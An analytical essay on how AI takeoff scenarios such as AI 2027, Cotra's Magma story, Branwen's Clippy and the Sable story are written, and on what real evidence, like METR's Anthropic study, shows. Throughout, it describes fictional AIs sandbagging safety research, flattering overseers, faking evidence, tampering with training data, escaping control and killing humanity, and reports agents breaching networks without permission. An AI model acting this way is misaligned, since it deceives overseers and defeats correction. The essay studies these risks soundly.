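In March the researchers lose the ability to read the AI's reasoning. Earlier models reasoned in written English, but Agent-3 passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry over a thousand times as much information. Researchers must ask Agent-3 to translate the numbers or try to interpret them with tools that don't work very well. AI 2027 acknowledges that real AI systems might still be reasoning in English when they automate AI research, in which case people would notice problems much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

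By April the staff can't keep up with checking Agent-3's work, because people need several days to double-check what it does in one. If they need three, then after thirty days they have checked only the first ten days' work. Agent-2 helps with the checking, but it is less clever than Agent-3. Agent-3 sometimes flatters people and covers up its failures, though the staff catch it doing so less often as honesty training continues. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it has become either more honest or better at lying, and they don't yet tell the reader which.

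In June most of the staff can no longer contribute. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AIs, while others watch the performance figures go up. The best researchers still have useful ideas, but when they propose one, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks earlier and it didn't work. These researchers work in shifts around the clock and wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. According to a box beside the scene, research would slow by half without the humans, so they still matter more than the scene suggests.

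By September the staff can barely follow what the AIs are doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the staff's relationship with the AIs to that of a board of directors with its company. Employees have started to say "Agent-4 thinks that", as if hundreds of thousands of copies were one colleague.

The narrator has known more than OpenBrain's staff for some time. In mid-2026 the reader learns that China's leaders are wondering whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for something better, and in May 2027 that the security checks have missed one spy. Somebody in the story knows each of these facts, but in September the narrator reports, for the first time, important facts that no human knows: Agent-4 has not taken on the goals its makers intended, regards their rules as an annoyance, and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

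The staff have only circumstantial evidence. Agent-4 does some safety research better when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been doing the research badly on purpose. Monitors of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception at odd moments, but they also give false alarms. A version limited to what the staff knew would have had to tell the events of September through their memo and the quarrel over it. Readers could then have judged the evidence for themselves, as a real safety team would have to, whereas readers of the published version already know that Agent-4 is deceiving the staff.

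Even this evidence exists only because the writers chose to include it. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it very plausible that the company would never catch Agent-4. If Agent-4 were never caught, there would be no memo, leak or committee vote about it, and neither ending could begin as written.

### Two votes apart

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be hostile. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra training and monitoring at almost full speed. On the website, the reader then chooses an ending.

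| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| What the company does next | Makes quick fixes until the warning signs go away | Cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, catches them contradicting one another, and shuts Agent-4 down |
| The successor | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to keep the world safe for Agent-4 | Safer-1, which is slower at research but reasons in English |
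| What reassures the overseers later | Evidence that Agent-5 selects or fakes | Tests and arguments that are mostly the work of AIs and turn out to be right |
| America and China | Both countries' AIs are misaligned, and they make a deal that suits themselves | China's AI is misaligned and bargains in secret with America's, which reports the talks to the White House |
| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon | People are prosperous under a world government that America controls |

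If two of the ten committee members had changed their minds, one result would have turned into the other. Lifland said in his August 2026 AXRP interview that the team wanted to show what would have to differ for things to go well. The team also worried that readers would think a single ending was more certain than it was.

Lifland said that the slowdown ending needs luck as well as the vote, because two or three months of extra safety work have to be enough. The team spent a while trying to write a better ending that would still work if the problem took much longer, but couldn't make the international politics believable. A forecaster therefore needs at least two probabilities. Suppose the committee has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down, and a short delay has a 50 percent chance of being enough. The good ending then has a 20 percent chance, half of what someone who looked only at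 the vote would expect.

The slowdown ending isn't entirely happy either, because Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the Oversight Committee, which by then controls the world's most powerful AI, ever gives that control back.

In this ending, the staff understand the research again, but only for a few months. They can read the reasoning of Safer-1 and its successor, Safer-2. They can't properly read Safer-3, and by April 2028 it has designed Safer-4, which is far cleverer than any person. The technical staff stare at their screens while AIs tutor them, and they disagree about whether Safer-4 has the right goals. In the race ending, people can still look at all of the code but can't understand it. By then, an honest diary by an employee might read much the same in either ending, because employees don't know whether they are safe, though the narrator does.

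### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and the three worked on it for another nine months. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but rewrote several drafts, including the last. Lifland told AXRP that his rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the project's success.

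The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in the preface to the printed version that they did this many times, without aiming for a particular ending.

Inference magazine's *Review: AI 2027* expressed the opposite suspicion, that the scenario was "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen". The drafting method is a good answer to this about the ending, which the writers did not start from, but a weaker one about the date, because they more or less began with a year. Lifland said that the overall timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the team largely kept the timeline because changing it would have taken so much work.

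A writer who keeps asking what would happen next, and always picks the likelier outcome, will describe a future in which nothing surprising happens. Suppose a startling event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. The writer will leave it out every month, though it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at some point in three years. Lifland knew of this problem and thought the team had probably still included too few strange events. If they had added another, critics could have correctly objected that it was unlikely.

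The supplements, which the website presents together, played different parts in the writing. The compute forecast came early, and the team copied its figures into the story. The forecast of the AI's goals began when the team realised it didn't know what goals Agent-4 would have. The team listed hypotheses, which became the supplement, and put the most likely one into the story. Lifland recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The timelines and takeoff forecasts mostly explain judgements the team had already made. Refuting the compute forecast therefore removes something the story was built on, while refuting the timelines forecast, as titotal largely did, removes a published justification but doesn't refute the team's original hunch.

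The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as president or chief executive, discuss what they would do, and deal with the consequences as a referee moves time forward. Militaries use these games to prepare for wars that haven't happened, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's games about Taiwan.

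Games are useful to a scenario writer because the players don't have to follow the writer's plot. A writer working alone might have China accept a pause because the chapter needs one, but someone who has played China for two hours may refuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject.

These games are a poor source of probabilities, though. If 15 out of 25 games ended in a race, the rate in a much larger number of similar games could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, and the players might still behave differently from real presidents. Players also know that the game is about an AI takeoff, while most people in a real one would have to work out that it was happening while they were busy with other things. And whoever plays the AI is only as clever as a person, which is the problem Campbell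 pointed out to Vinge.

### The Omegas, Magma and OpenEye

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a different group of insiders. The Omega Team works in secret inside a large company and builds Prometheus, an AI that specialises in programming AI. The team starts it on a Friday morning. By 10 a.m. Prometheus has redesigned itself once, by 2 p.m. it is on its fifth version, and by nightfall the team has put the tenth to work earning money. It does small paid tasks online, then makes animated films, then produces inventions for the team to sell through front companies. The team uses the money to build a news empire and gain political influence, and it ends up running the world.

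The Omegas never lose control of Prometheus in this prologue. They keep it off the internet because they are afraid of it, and it does what they want. The humans deceive the public themselves, mainly through secrecy. The prologue therefore gives forecasters a danger to consider that doesn't involve misaligned AI. Its timeline is much less useful, because Tegmark gives no year and nine redesigns in a day leave no time for long training runs.

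In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a company and a model mainly to carry an argument. The company is Magma and the model is Alex. Magma trains Alex on a wide range of computer tasks and rewards it when human raters approve of the results. The argument then goes as follows:

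- To do well at so many tasks, Alex has to learn a lot about the world, including how people think and how its own training works.
- The raters sometimes make mistakes, and reward work that looks good over work that is good. A model that aims for high ratings will therefore score better than one that is always honest.
- While people can still check most of the work, both kinds of model behave well, so good behaviour in the laboratory can't show Magma which kind it has.
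- Magma then uses many copies of Alex to speed up research, including AI research, until people can't follow what the copies do. A model that had behaved well only because it paid to do so might no longer have a reason to.

Cotra states the three assumptions behind her conclusion: that companies race ahead, that this style of training is enough to produce very powerful AI, and that they make only the obvious efforts at safety. A critic can therefore say exactly which step is wrong, which is hard to do with a novel. But Magma's staff are barely characters. None of them leaks a memo or calls a vote, so the story lacks the decisions that make *AI 2027* useful to officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues still borrowed from Cotra's argument in *AI 2027*, where they describe Agent-3 as "playing the training game", her phrase for a model that behaves as its raters want, regardless of what it was supposed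 to learn.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. In his story, a company called OpenEye develops a dangerous model called U3. Like Agent-3, U3 starts to reason in a form that people can't read. Clymer also moves away from the staff's point of view to tell the reader what U3 is planning. U3 escapes the company's control, sets off a war between America and China, and spreads disease, and only a small remnant of humanity survives.

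The agreement between Clymer's story and *AI 2027* is weak evidence for either, because their writers belong to one small field and had read many of the same arguments, including Cotra's.

### What the view from inside leaves out

A story that stays inside one company tends to give everyone else a small part. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies ask in July 2027 for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail to get them. In the slowdown ending, the President shuts down the AI projects of the next five companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only deployment outside the company, so the institute learns nothing. The public appears mostly through poll results. By the end, OpenBrain's committee, the White House or Beijing makes almost every important decision.

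The AI Futures Project took up part of this problem in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It noted that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and wrote a new scenario in which two of them, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain alone slowed down for three months, both American rivals would overtake it, so the committee's 6–4 vote could no longer settle the matter. But the takeoff would also be harder to keep secret, because three companies employ more people who might talk.

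The reviewer in Inference magazine thinks the governments behave unrealistically too. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China, and the President sees no reason to stop while he is winning. The reviewer argues that great powers don't think like this. A country that fears it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent may do something desperate, so both sides would want to prove to each other that the balance was holding.

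Part of the story can be defended against this objection. By the time the committee celebrates, Agent-5 is choosing the evidence its members see, so they could be badly wrong about the danger. That defence doesn't work in the slowdown ending, where Safer-3 sets out the President's options in February 2028 and warns that racing hard could lead to nuclear war, and he chooses to race hard anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, but the reviewer's complaint was that a president wouldn't make this one.

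The reviewer also doubts that anyone would run OpenBrain this way. In March 2027 the company uses about 1.2 million chips to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and 5 million for experiments, which leaves each copy 25 chips to experiment on. Researchers at real companies already complain that they have more ideas than chips to test them with. The reviewer would run about 33,000 copies and use the freed chips for experiments. The reviewer expects automated coders to make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, while the team estimates 5 times. If the reviewer is right, choosing experiments remains the most valuable job in the company, and the people who do it stay useful for longer. The scene where they sit and watch the figures rise would then come well after June.

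*The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a sceptical blog post, identifies the machine's behaviour as the weak point, since nobody can predict what a sufficiently advanced machine will do. Its author finds the human side much more believable, because companies are already rushing to keep ahead of one another and governments are letting them. Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept the point about the machine. At the October fork, they compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but they argue that the story would have lost much of its value if it had simply announced that the AI found a way to win. They invite anyone who disagrees to write another branch from the point where theirs first goes wrong.

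A forecaster can use this division. Until the summer of 2027, the story depends mainly on things that people with experience of companies and governments can judge, such as whether a firm would hold back its best model and whether a president would allow that. From September, it depends on Agent-4's private aims, and those people know no more about these than anyone else does.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders lack access to what insiders know. Employees see the warning signs in September, when the public has never heard of Agent-4. The public learns of it in October only because one person leaks a memo. When the government demanded security clearances in May, OpenBrain had sidelined or fired employees who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would become whistleblowers. If it had screened its staff a little more thoroughly, an outside forecaster would have reached November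 with no evidence of misalignment.

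## Telling it through the machine

*AI 2027* does not reveal what the AI privately wants until the story reaches September 2027. Other writers enter the machine's mind much sooner, or let it narrate. Their readers learn when the machine changed and what it wants, which neither a customer nor an employee could have told them. But the writer then has to portray the kind of thinking that Campbell told Vinge nobody could write.

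### From one second to one century

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, a researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, starts a routine experiment and goes out to a bar. His program, HQU, generates many small neural networks, keeps those that score best on a wide range of tasks, and varies them to make more. At three in the morning, one of the networks realizes that it is a program in training, and after that the story mostly follows its thoughts.

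The headings run from "1 Second" through a minute, an hour, a day, a week, a month, a year and a decade to "1 Century". Each marks a period between 4 and 60 times as long as the one before, whereas the chapters of *AI 2027* cover shorter periods as the takeoff speeds up. Branwen still devotes most of the text to a single week, split into eight days from Friday to Friday. The month gets a few short paragraphs, and the last three headings have no text under them. The blank space represents Vinge's opaque wall, and it means that the story makes no claims about anything after the first month. The headings count from the start of the experiment, so a forecaster can learn how fast the takeoff goes even though the story is undated.

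Branwen shows the mind growing partly by renaming it. HQU becomes Clippy, after an imaginary AI that wants to make paperclips, then "Clippæ" as its copies multiply, then Clippy2 once it has trained a successor. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* called the gradual renaming "delightfully chilling".

The narrator also uses numbers, some more meaningful than others. Early on, the story suggests that a program gains about 200 Elo points when it searches with ten times as much computing power, which turns an even chance of winning into roughly 75 percent. That agrees with the Elo formula. Later, when computing power has grown more than ten-thousandfold, the narrator says that Elo points have stopped being meaningful. By the same rule the gain would be 800 points, or a 99 percent chance of winning, which is still a meaningful claim that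 a critic could dispute. The narrator then makes Clippy2 "something like" seven times smarter than its predecessor because it is a thousand times larger and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, though logarithms to base 10 would have made it three times smarter.

Another calculation seems to contain a mistake, which readers can find only because Branwen wrote out the steps. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 chips, each as powerful as eight ordinary devices. Clippæ runs for a week on half a billion devices, which amounts to about 100,000 times as much computing power. The largest human project used 100 times as much as HQU, so Clippæ has used about 1,000 times as much as that project. The narrator concludes that people account for 10 percent of all the computing power ever used for the largest AI runs. But the narrator also says that spending on these runs doubles every eighteen months, which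 would make the total for all earlier periods about equal to the latest one. The human share would then be well under 1 percent, unless people had recently carried out dozens of runs as big as their biggest.

By "1 Month" the narrator has stopped explaining plans and instead chants about thousands of thousands of stories and futures. The narrator adds that the right action does not feel hard to Clippæ, "just obvious". The reader learns how superhuman thinking feels without seeing the thinking itself.

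### A story with references

Branwen said he wanted to stretch readers' imaginations and help them see the machine learning of 2022 with fresh eyes, using only kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about. The story links its technical steps to research papers and real incidents. In the LessWrong discussion, Branwen said he wanted people to dismiss the story as made-up technobabble on a first reading, then follow the links on a second and find that one thing after another existed. His website therefore hides the links until the reader reaches the end. He admitted that he might be greatly overestimating how many people would read it again.

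Some readers who followed the links were unconvinced. One followed a link about MuZero, a program that plays board games. The story implied that such a network learns to search ahead internally, but the reader objected that MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. Another answered that the network learns to predict the result of that search, so it might pick up some of the skill. A third called the links a "Gish gallop", a debating trick in which a speaker makes more arguments than anyone can answer. That seems unfair, since the links support successive steps of one argument. A better objection came from a reader who knew many of the papers and still could not work out how HQU was put together, or whether its knowledge of the world would survive from one task to the next. The links can show that each component exists, but the claim that the components would combine into Clippy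 is Branwen's own, and no paper covers it.

The detail also follows the author's expertise. Readers complained that the story covers software at length but passes quickly over factories and physical labour, which might slow a takeoff far more than software would. A cryptographer objected that one episode depends on a kind of arithmetic that no real system of that type would use, because it would make a one-second calculation take minutes or hours. Branwen replied that the industry is full of bad designs. Someone who knows one of these fields can judge the passages about it, but most readers can't tell which passages are careful and which are hasty.

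### What has dated since 2022

The clearest sign of the story's age is its reporting threshold for training runs. In Branwen's future, companies must report any run above 50,000 petaflop-days, a threshold that governments set after a disaster with an AI that needed more than 75,000 to train. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the threshold is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after Branwen's story appeared, and by the figures in *AI 2027*, training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the threshold.

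HQU begins with random programs and reinvents neural networks through trial and error, a line of research that did not lead to companies' best models. The leading systems of the following years were instead large language models that learned from human writing. The difference affects the story's central scene, in which a model discovers that it is in training, a breakthrough that experts had expected only from models at least 100 times larger. Real models gained this knowledge gradually and in public, so a forecaster waiting for a sudden awakening would have missed it. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes a news report about Anthropic's Claude 3, which seemed to realise that it was being tested, and a study of language models that pretend to share their developers' aims.

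The careless supervision has aged better. MoogleBook lets an experimental program use live websites because nothing really bad has happened so far. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission during cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

### Where Clippy gets its motives

HQU wants only to score well, so Branwen has to explain how it comes to want power. Among its training texts, HQU finds a story about an evil AI called Clippy, notices that Clippy's history resembles its own, and assigns a tiny probability to being Clippy. It then becomes slightly more inclined to do what Clippy would do, takes this as further evidence that it is Clippy, and becomes more inclined still.

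This is the most useful part of the story for a forecaster, because researchers could test it. They could train two similar models, one without stories about rebellious AI in its data, and compare their behavior. One of Branwen's readers posted paragraphs evidently meant for future language models, insisting that a friendlier fictional AI was more likely to exist than Clippy. Another suggested filling the internet with stories of AI that turns out well. A third pointed out that this might not work within the story, since HQU favors Clippy for the chance of an enormous score, which friendly characters seldom offer.

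Elsewhere the story makes Clippy more human than its origins justify. Clippy worries that someone is hunting for it, and the Clippy2s "pity" their predecessor for being stupid. Its tactics are mostly things people have already done, often with links to real examples, so they set a lower bound on what a superhuman mind could do. Branwen expects critics to object to describing Clippy as wanting and planning, so he inserts a mock apology conceding that Clippy2 only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", then adds that the deaths are real. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a machine without consciousness can't be dangerous, but it doesn't settle whether such a machine would feel anything like pity, or even behave as if it did.

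### Sable's fourteen thousand years

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a similar story about an AI called Sable. A company called Galvanic leaves Sable to think about difficult mathematics overnight, and the narrator reports its thoughts. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story, quotes several passages that report Sable's thoughts.

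One passage expresses the amount of thinking an AI does as the time a person would need to do it. Sable reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, at a hundred lists per second on each of 200,000 chips, and produces more than a trillion lists in sixteen hours. If each list were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think that much. The figure is easy to grasp, but it measures only the quantity of thinking, and Vinge's sped-up dog would not gain any human insight even with that much time.

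To convey the quality of Sable's thinking, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to the shift from folk beliefs to science. Sable thinks so much about how to think that its thoughts turn into a different language, as the language of science differs from that of folk beliefs. Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten mentions their example, which contrasts gods throwing lightning with electrical discharges in a storm. Readers can follow the comparison because people have already taken that step and now look back at their ancestors as Sable would look back at them. But the technique works only for steps humans have already taken, so it can't give an example of the next one.

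Much of Sable's behaviour is recognisable. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention. According to Alexander's summary, it also delays making itself much smarter because it isn't sure that the improved version would share its aims. That sounds like human caution, though almost any agent with goals would have a reason for it. AI in Context's video makes Sable more ordinary still. It reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, which suggested to the video's makers that the story might not need major breakthroughs.

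### The argument over the path and the ending

Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, found the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic". He objected most to the "parallel scaling" that makes Sable cleverer the more chips it runs on. This invention changes the plot from many AIs slowly improving to a single AI suddenly becoming dangerous, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect but more moderate researchers don't. Alexander wrote that they should have spent more time defending the technique if they think it is likely, and that otherwise they have rigged the story in their own favour. He also complained that each new twist gives readers another chance to decide that the whole story sounds crazy.

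Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made a related complaint in her review, *More Was Possible* (2025). A very fast takeoff plays a major role in the story, she writes, yet the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. After seeing an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier still disagreed, arguing that without a sharp break between today's AI and the dangerous kind, people would have more than one chance to learn how to control it.

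*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the story deliberately keeps Sable from improving itself much, and delays vast superintelligence until people have already lost power, to show that the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. This answers only half of the objection, because parallel scaling still lifts Sable well beyond earlier models in a single night. A story in which Sable's abilities grew gradually over five years would have answered Collier much better.

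Critics also complained about the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* cited an awkward clause about Sable as an example of the book's "torturous sentence structures" and said that its "fantasy-novel flourishes" made the case look less competent. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by a company that works on automating labour, argued that the book contains so much allegory and fiction that its premises are hard to identify, let alone test.

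Yudkowsky and Soares answer many such questions on the book's website. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say they chose the path because it was plausible and easy to write, and that no one can foresee the order of future breakthroughs any more than the exact weather a month from now. They do predict the endpoint, because they think almost every path leads to it. They would have liked to show this with ten stories, or a hundred, but had no room, so they list three other openings. In one, researchers find a better way for AI to learn or remember. In another, progress stalls for years before a breakthrough. In the last, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads slowly through the economy until, on an ordinary day, it could push people aside.

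*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was written to be especially slow and comprehensible because readers would have found a faster one less plausible, even though real events might well go faster. It also says the true future will probably be full of strange details that would only confuse a reader, so the story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic". The exception is the ending, which the list of answers for that part of the book calls the writers' "actual best guess".

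In principle, a forecaster can be sure of an outcome without knowing the path, as with Deep Blue's victories. But one story can't show that other stories would end the same way. The three alternative openings take up only a few lines each, and even a hundred stories would be weak evidence if people who already expected disaster had written them all. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the arguments in the first part of the book have to make the case, so a forecaster should look there for a probability and treat Sable as an illustration. This also limits the story's value as a warning. The authors lose nothing if Galvanic's method never appears, and they can't claim much credit if something like it does.

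### Minds that speak for themselves

In Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), which Branwen lists among fiction related to takeoffs, the narrator is the character whose intelligence grows. Leon Greco suffers brain damage when he nearly drowns, and an experimental hormone makes him far more intelligent than he was before the accident. He tells the story in the first person and present tense, so the reader has no calmer observer to rely on.

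Greco's progress is easy to follow at first because he improves at things readers can imagine doing better, such as remembering and passing tests. Later he finds ordinary language inadequate and starts to design a new one. Readers never see the new language, only Greco's English account of thoughts that he says English cannot express, so they have to take his word for the difference. For much of the plot he outwits government agents, as the hero of an ordinary thriller might. He then meets a second enhanced man, Reynolds, and they fight because Reynolds wants to save the world, while Greco wants mainly to understand and to enjoy the beauty of what he understands.

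These are human motives, but Chiang has a reason for them that Branwen's story and the Sable story lack, because Greco began as a human. His human origin also makes him a poor model for AI. A forecaster could learn from Chiang's story that two superhuman minds may agree on how intelligent they are and disagree about everything else, but could not use it to guess what a machine would want.

In *Golem XIV* (1981), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem lets the machine speak but never narrates its thoughts. The American military builds Golem to plan strategy, finds that it would rather do philosophy, and hands it over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures. The book contains two of the lectures, one about humanity and one about Golem itself, along with introductory pieces and an afterword by fictional people who knew it. One piece advises visitors that Golem has no personality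 or character in any sense they would recognise, although it may act as if it had.

The warning deals with the problem of motive better than Branwen's joke does. Golem sounds patient, vain and rather contemptuous, and the reader can't tell whether any of this is real or just its way of addressing people. Lem conveys its intelligence by having it look down on subjects that matter to humans. It treats living things, for example, as little more than a way for the genetic code to pass itself on. The idea is striking, but a human could have had it. Golem also claims that zones of silence separate different levels of intelligence, so a mind that rises far enough can no longer talk to those below. Eventually Golem stops speaking. The afterword discusses whether it broke down or moved on to a higher level, but leaves the question open.

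Lem's method gives no growth rate and explains very little about how a takeoff would work. But his fictional editors have only what real observers would have, the machine's statements and then its silence, and they disagree about both.

### Knowing too much

Telling a takeoff story from the machine's point of view works best for explaining motives and mechanisms. Branwen explains in a few paragraphs how a program that only maximizes its score might come to imitate a villain, which an employee's diary could hardly do. Once a story describes a mechanism, a researcher can look for it independently of the plot.

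The viewpoint is a much less reliable guide to detection. Branwen writes that HQU's awakening would have shown up in the training charts as "merely a little bump", lost among the usual variation. An engineer looking at the chart would see many bumps of that size and have no reason to stop at this one. A reader may feel that an alert engineer would have spotted it, because the reader has just watched HQU wake up and knows which bump it was. The Riemann hypothesis raises the same difficulty. Readers know that Sable is holding back a proof, but Galvanic sees an AI that failed to solve a problem no mathematician had solved. Galvanic would see the same thing if Sable were incapable of the proof, so it can't tell from the missing proof whether Sable is hiding one.

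The viewpoint can also mislead in the other direction, because an author writing as an all-knowing narrator can make every safeguard fail. In Branwen's story, nobody is at work at three in the morning, no auditor exists, and the alarms are set for the wrong quantity. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the check that should have caught Sable's new way of thinking is not triggered. Each failure is believable, but the author chose it, so it is not evidence that people at real laboratories would fail to notice.

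Branwen partly remedies this with bracketed passages that follow the MoogleBook researcher through the week. He wakes in the night and worries about his experiment's settings, gets a paper into a conference, and wastes Monday arguing online. These passages leave out the machine's thoughts and show roughly what the takeoff looks like to the man who started it. He notices one direct effect, when his cryptocurrency becomes worthless, and blames an ordinary hacker.

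## Working out what evidence would reach observers

The researcher in Branwen's story starts a takeoff himself and learns almost nothing about it. In a story with more characters, people would learn different things at different times, and a writer can easily lose track. One remedy is to keep a record, alongside the plot, of who could know what and when. The record stops the writer from giving characters knowledge they couldn't have, and its entries for the public show what evidence a forecaster in that world would have.

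### Keeping the record

The writer first lists the story's events, including the secret ones, and then the traces each event would leave. A trace could be a model release, an internal test score, a bill for computing power, a remark by an employee or an accident. For each trace, the writer notes who sees it and how long after the event.

In the earlier example, an AI alters its successor's training data in March, three months before the company releases a surprisingly good model. With a few invented events added, the record might look like this.

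| Event | Trace | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: AI starts to run most of the company's experiments | Logs of who proposed each experiment | Research staff, the same day | Never |
| | The cost of running the company's own models | Finance staff, in February | May, inside a larger total in the accounts |
| March: the AI alters the training data | An entry in the file's history | Nobody, because the AI deletes it | Never |
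| | An odd number on a chart | One engineer, the same day | Never, unless the engineer speaks |
| April: the successor finishes training | Internal test scores | Research staff, within days | June, when the company releases the model |
| May: AI agents break into another firm's network | Entries in that firm's logs | The firm's security staff, within days | Late May, when the firm announces it |

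The tampering is the most important event in the story but leaves the least evidence. If the writer wants somebody to act on it before June, it has to be the engineer. The public has only a total in the accounts, a break-in and a good new model, none of which points clearly to tampering.

Accidents are unusual because outsiders may see them before the developer does. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An independent account of the agents' behaviour took longer. METR's *Featured Research* dates the group's investigation to 26 August.

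People can also overlook a trace that has long been available to them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report, having not noticed it earlier. The record should therefore give both the date when somebody could have noticed a trace and the date when somebody did.

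A delay in releasing a model leaves the public's picture of a company more out of date when research is fast. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 takes over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027, and the public gets a cheaper version in July. At the published multipliers, OpenBrain makes 22 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those four months. With a constant multiplier of 1.5, it would have made six months of progress.

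### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best real case for a writer to apply this method to. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published their findings on 5 November. Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff surveys and internal forecasts. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In his discussion of the findings, Mowshowitz reports that the interviews left out particularly sensitive subjects and that Anthropic withheld a few other items.

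METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They disagreed among themselves, but most of those on the project accepted the doubling. Their conclusion carries some weight because they hadn't expected a large acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

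The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV quotes METR's comparison that one year's progress on these tests matches that of the previous two years. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is wider, presumably because it also allows for the index measuring the wrong thing.

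METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and declares the pace completely out of control. In its own much calmer summary, METR attributes most of today's acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, and adds that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

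METR compares the company with its own past, while a progress multiplier compares research with AI help to research without it, so "twice as fast" doesn't mean a multiplier of 2. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI the pace would still have reached 1.2, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. It would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025.

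METR also listed reasons its estimate might be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice. It could be too high because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal pace for those years would have been a quarter higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

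### Why the staff polls count for little

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5.

A twelvefold gain for individuals is consistent with a doubling for the company. If AI made 55 percent of a job 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go about twice as fast. But the polls can't show that this happened, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

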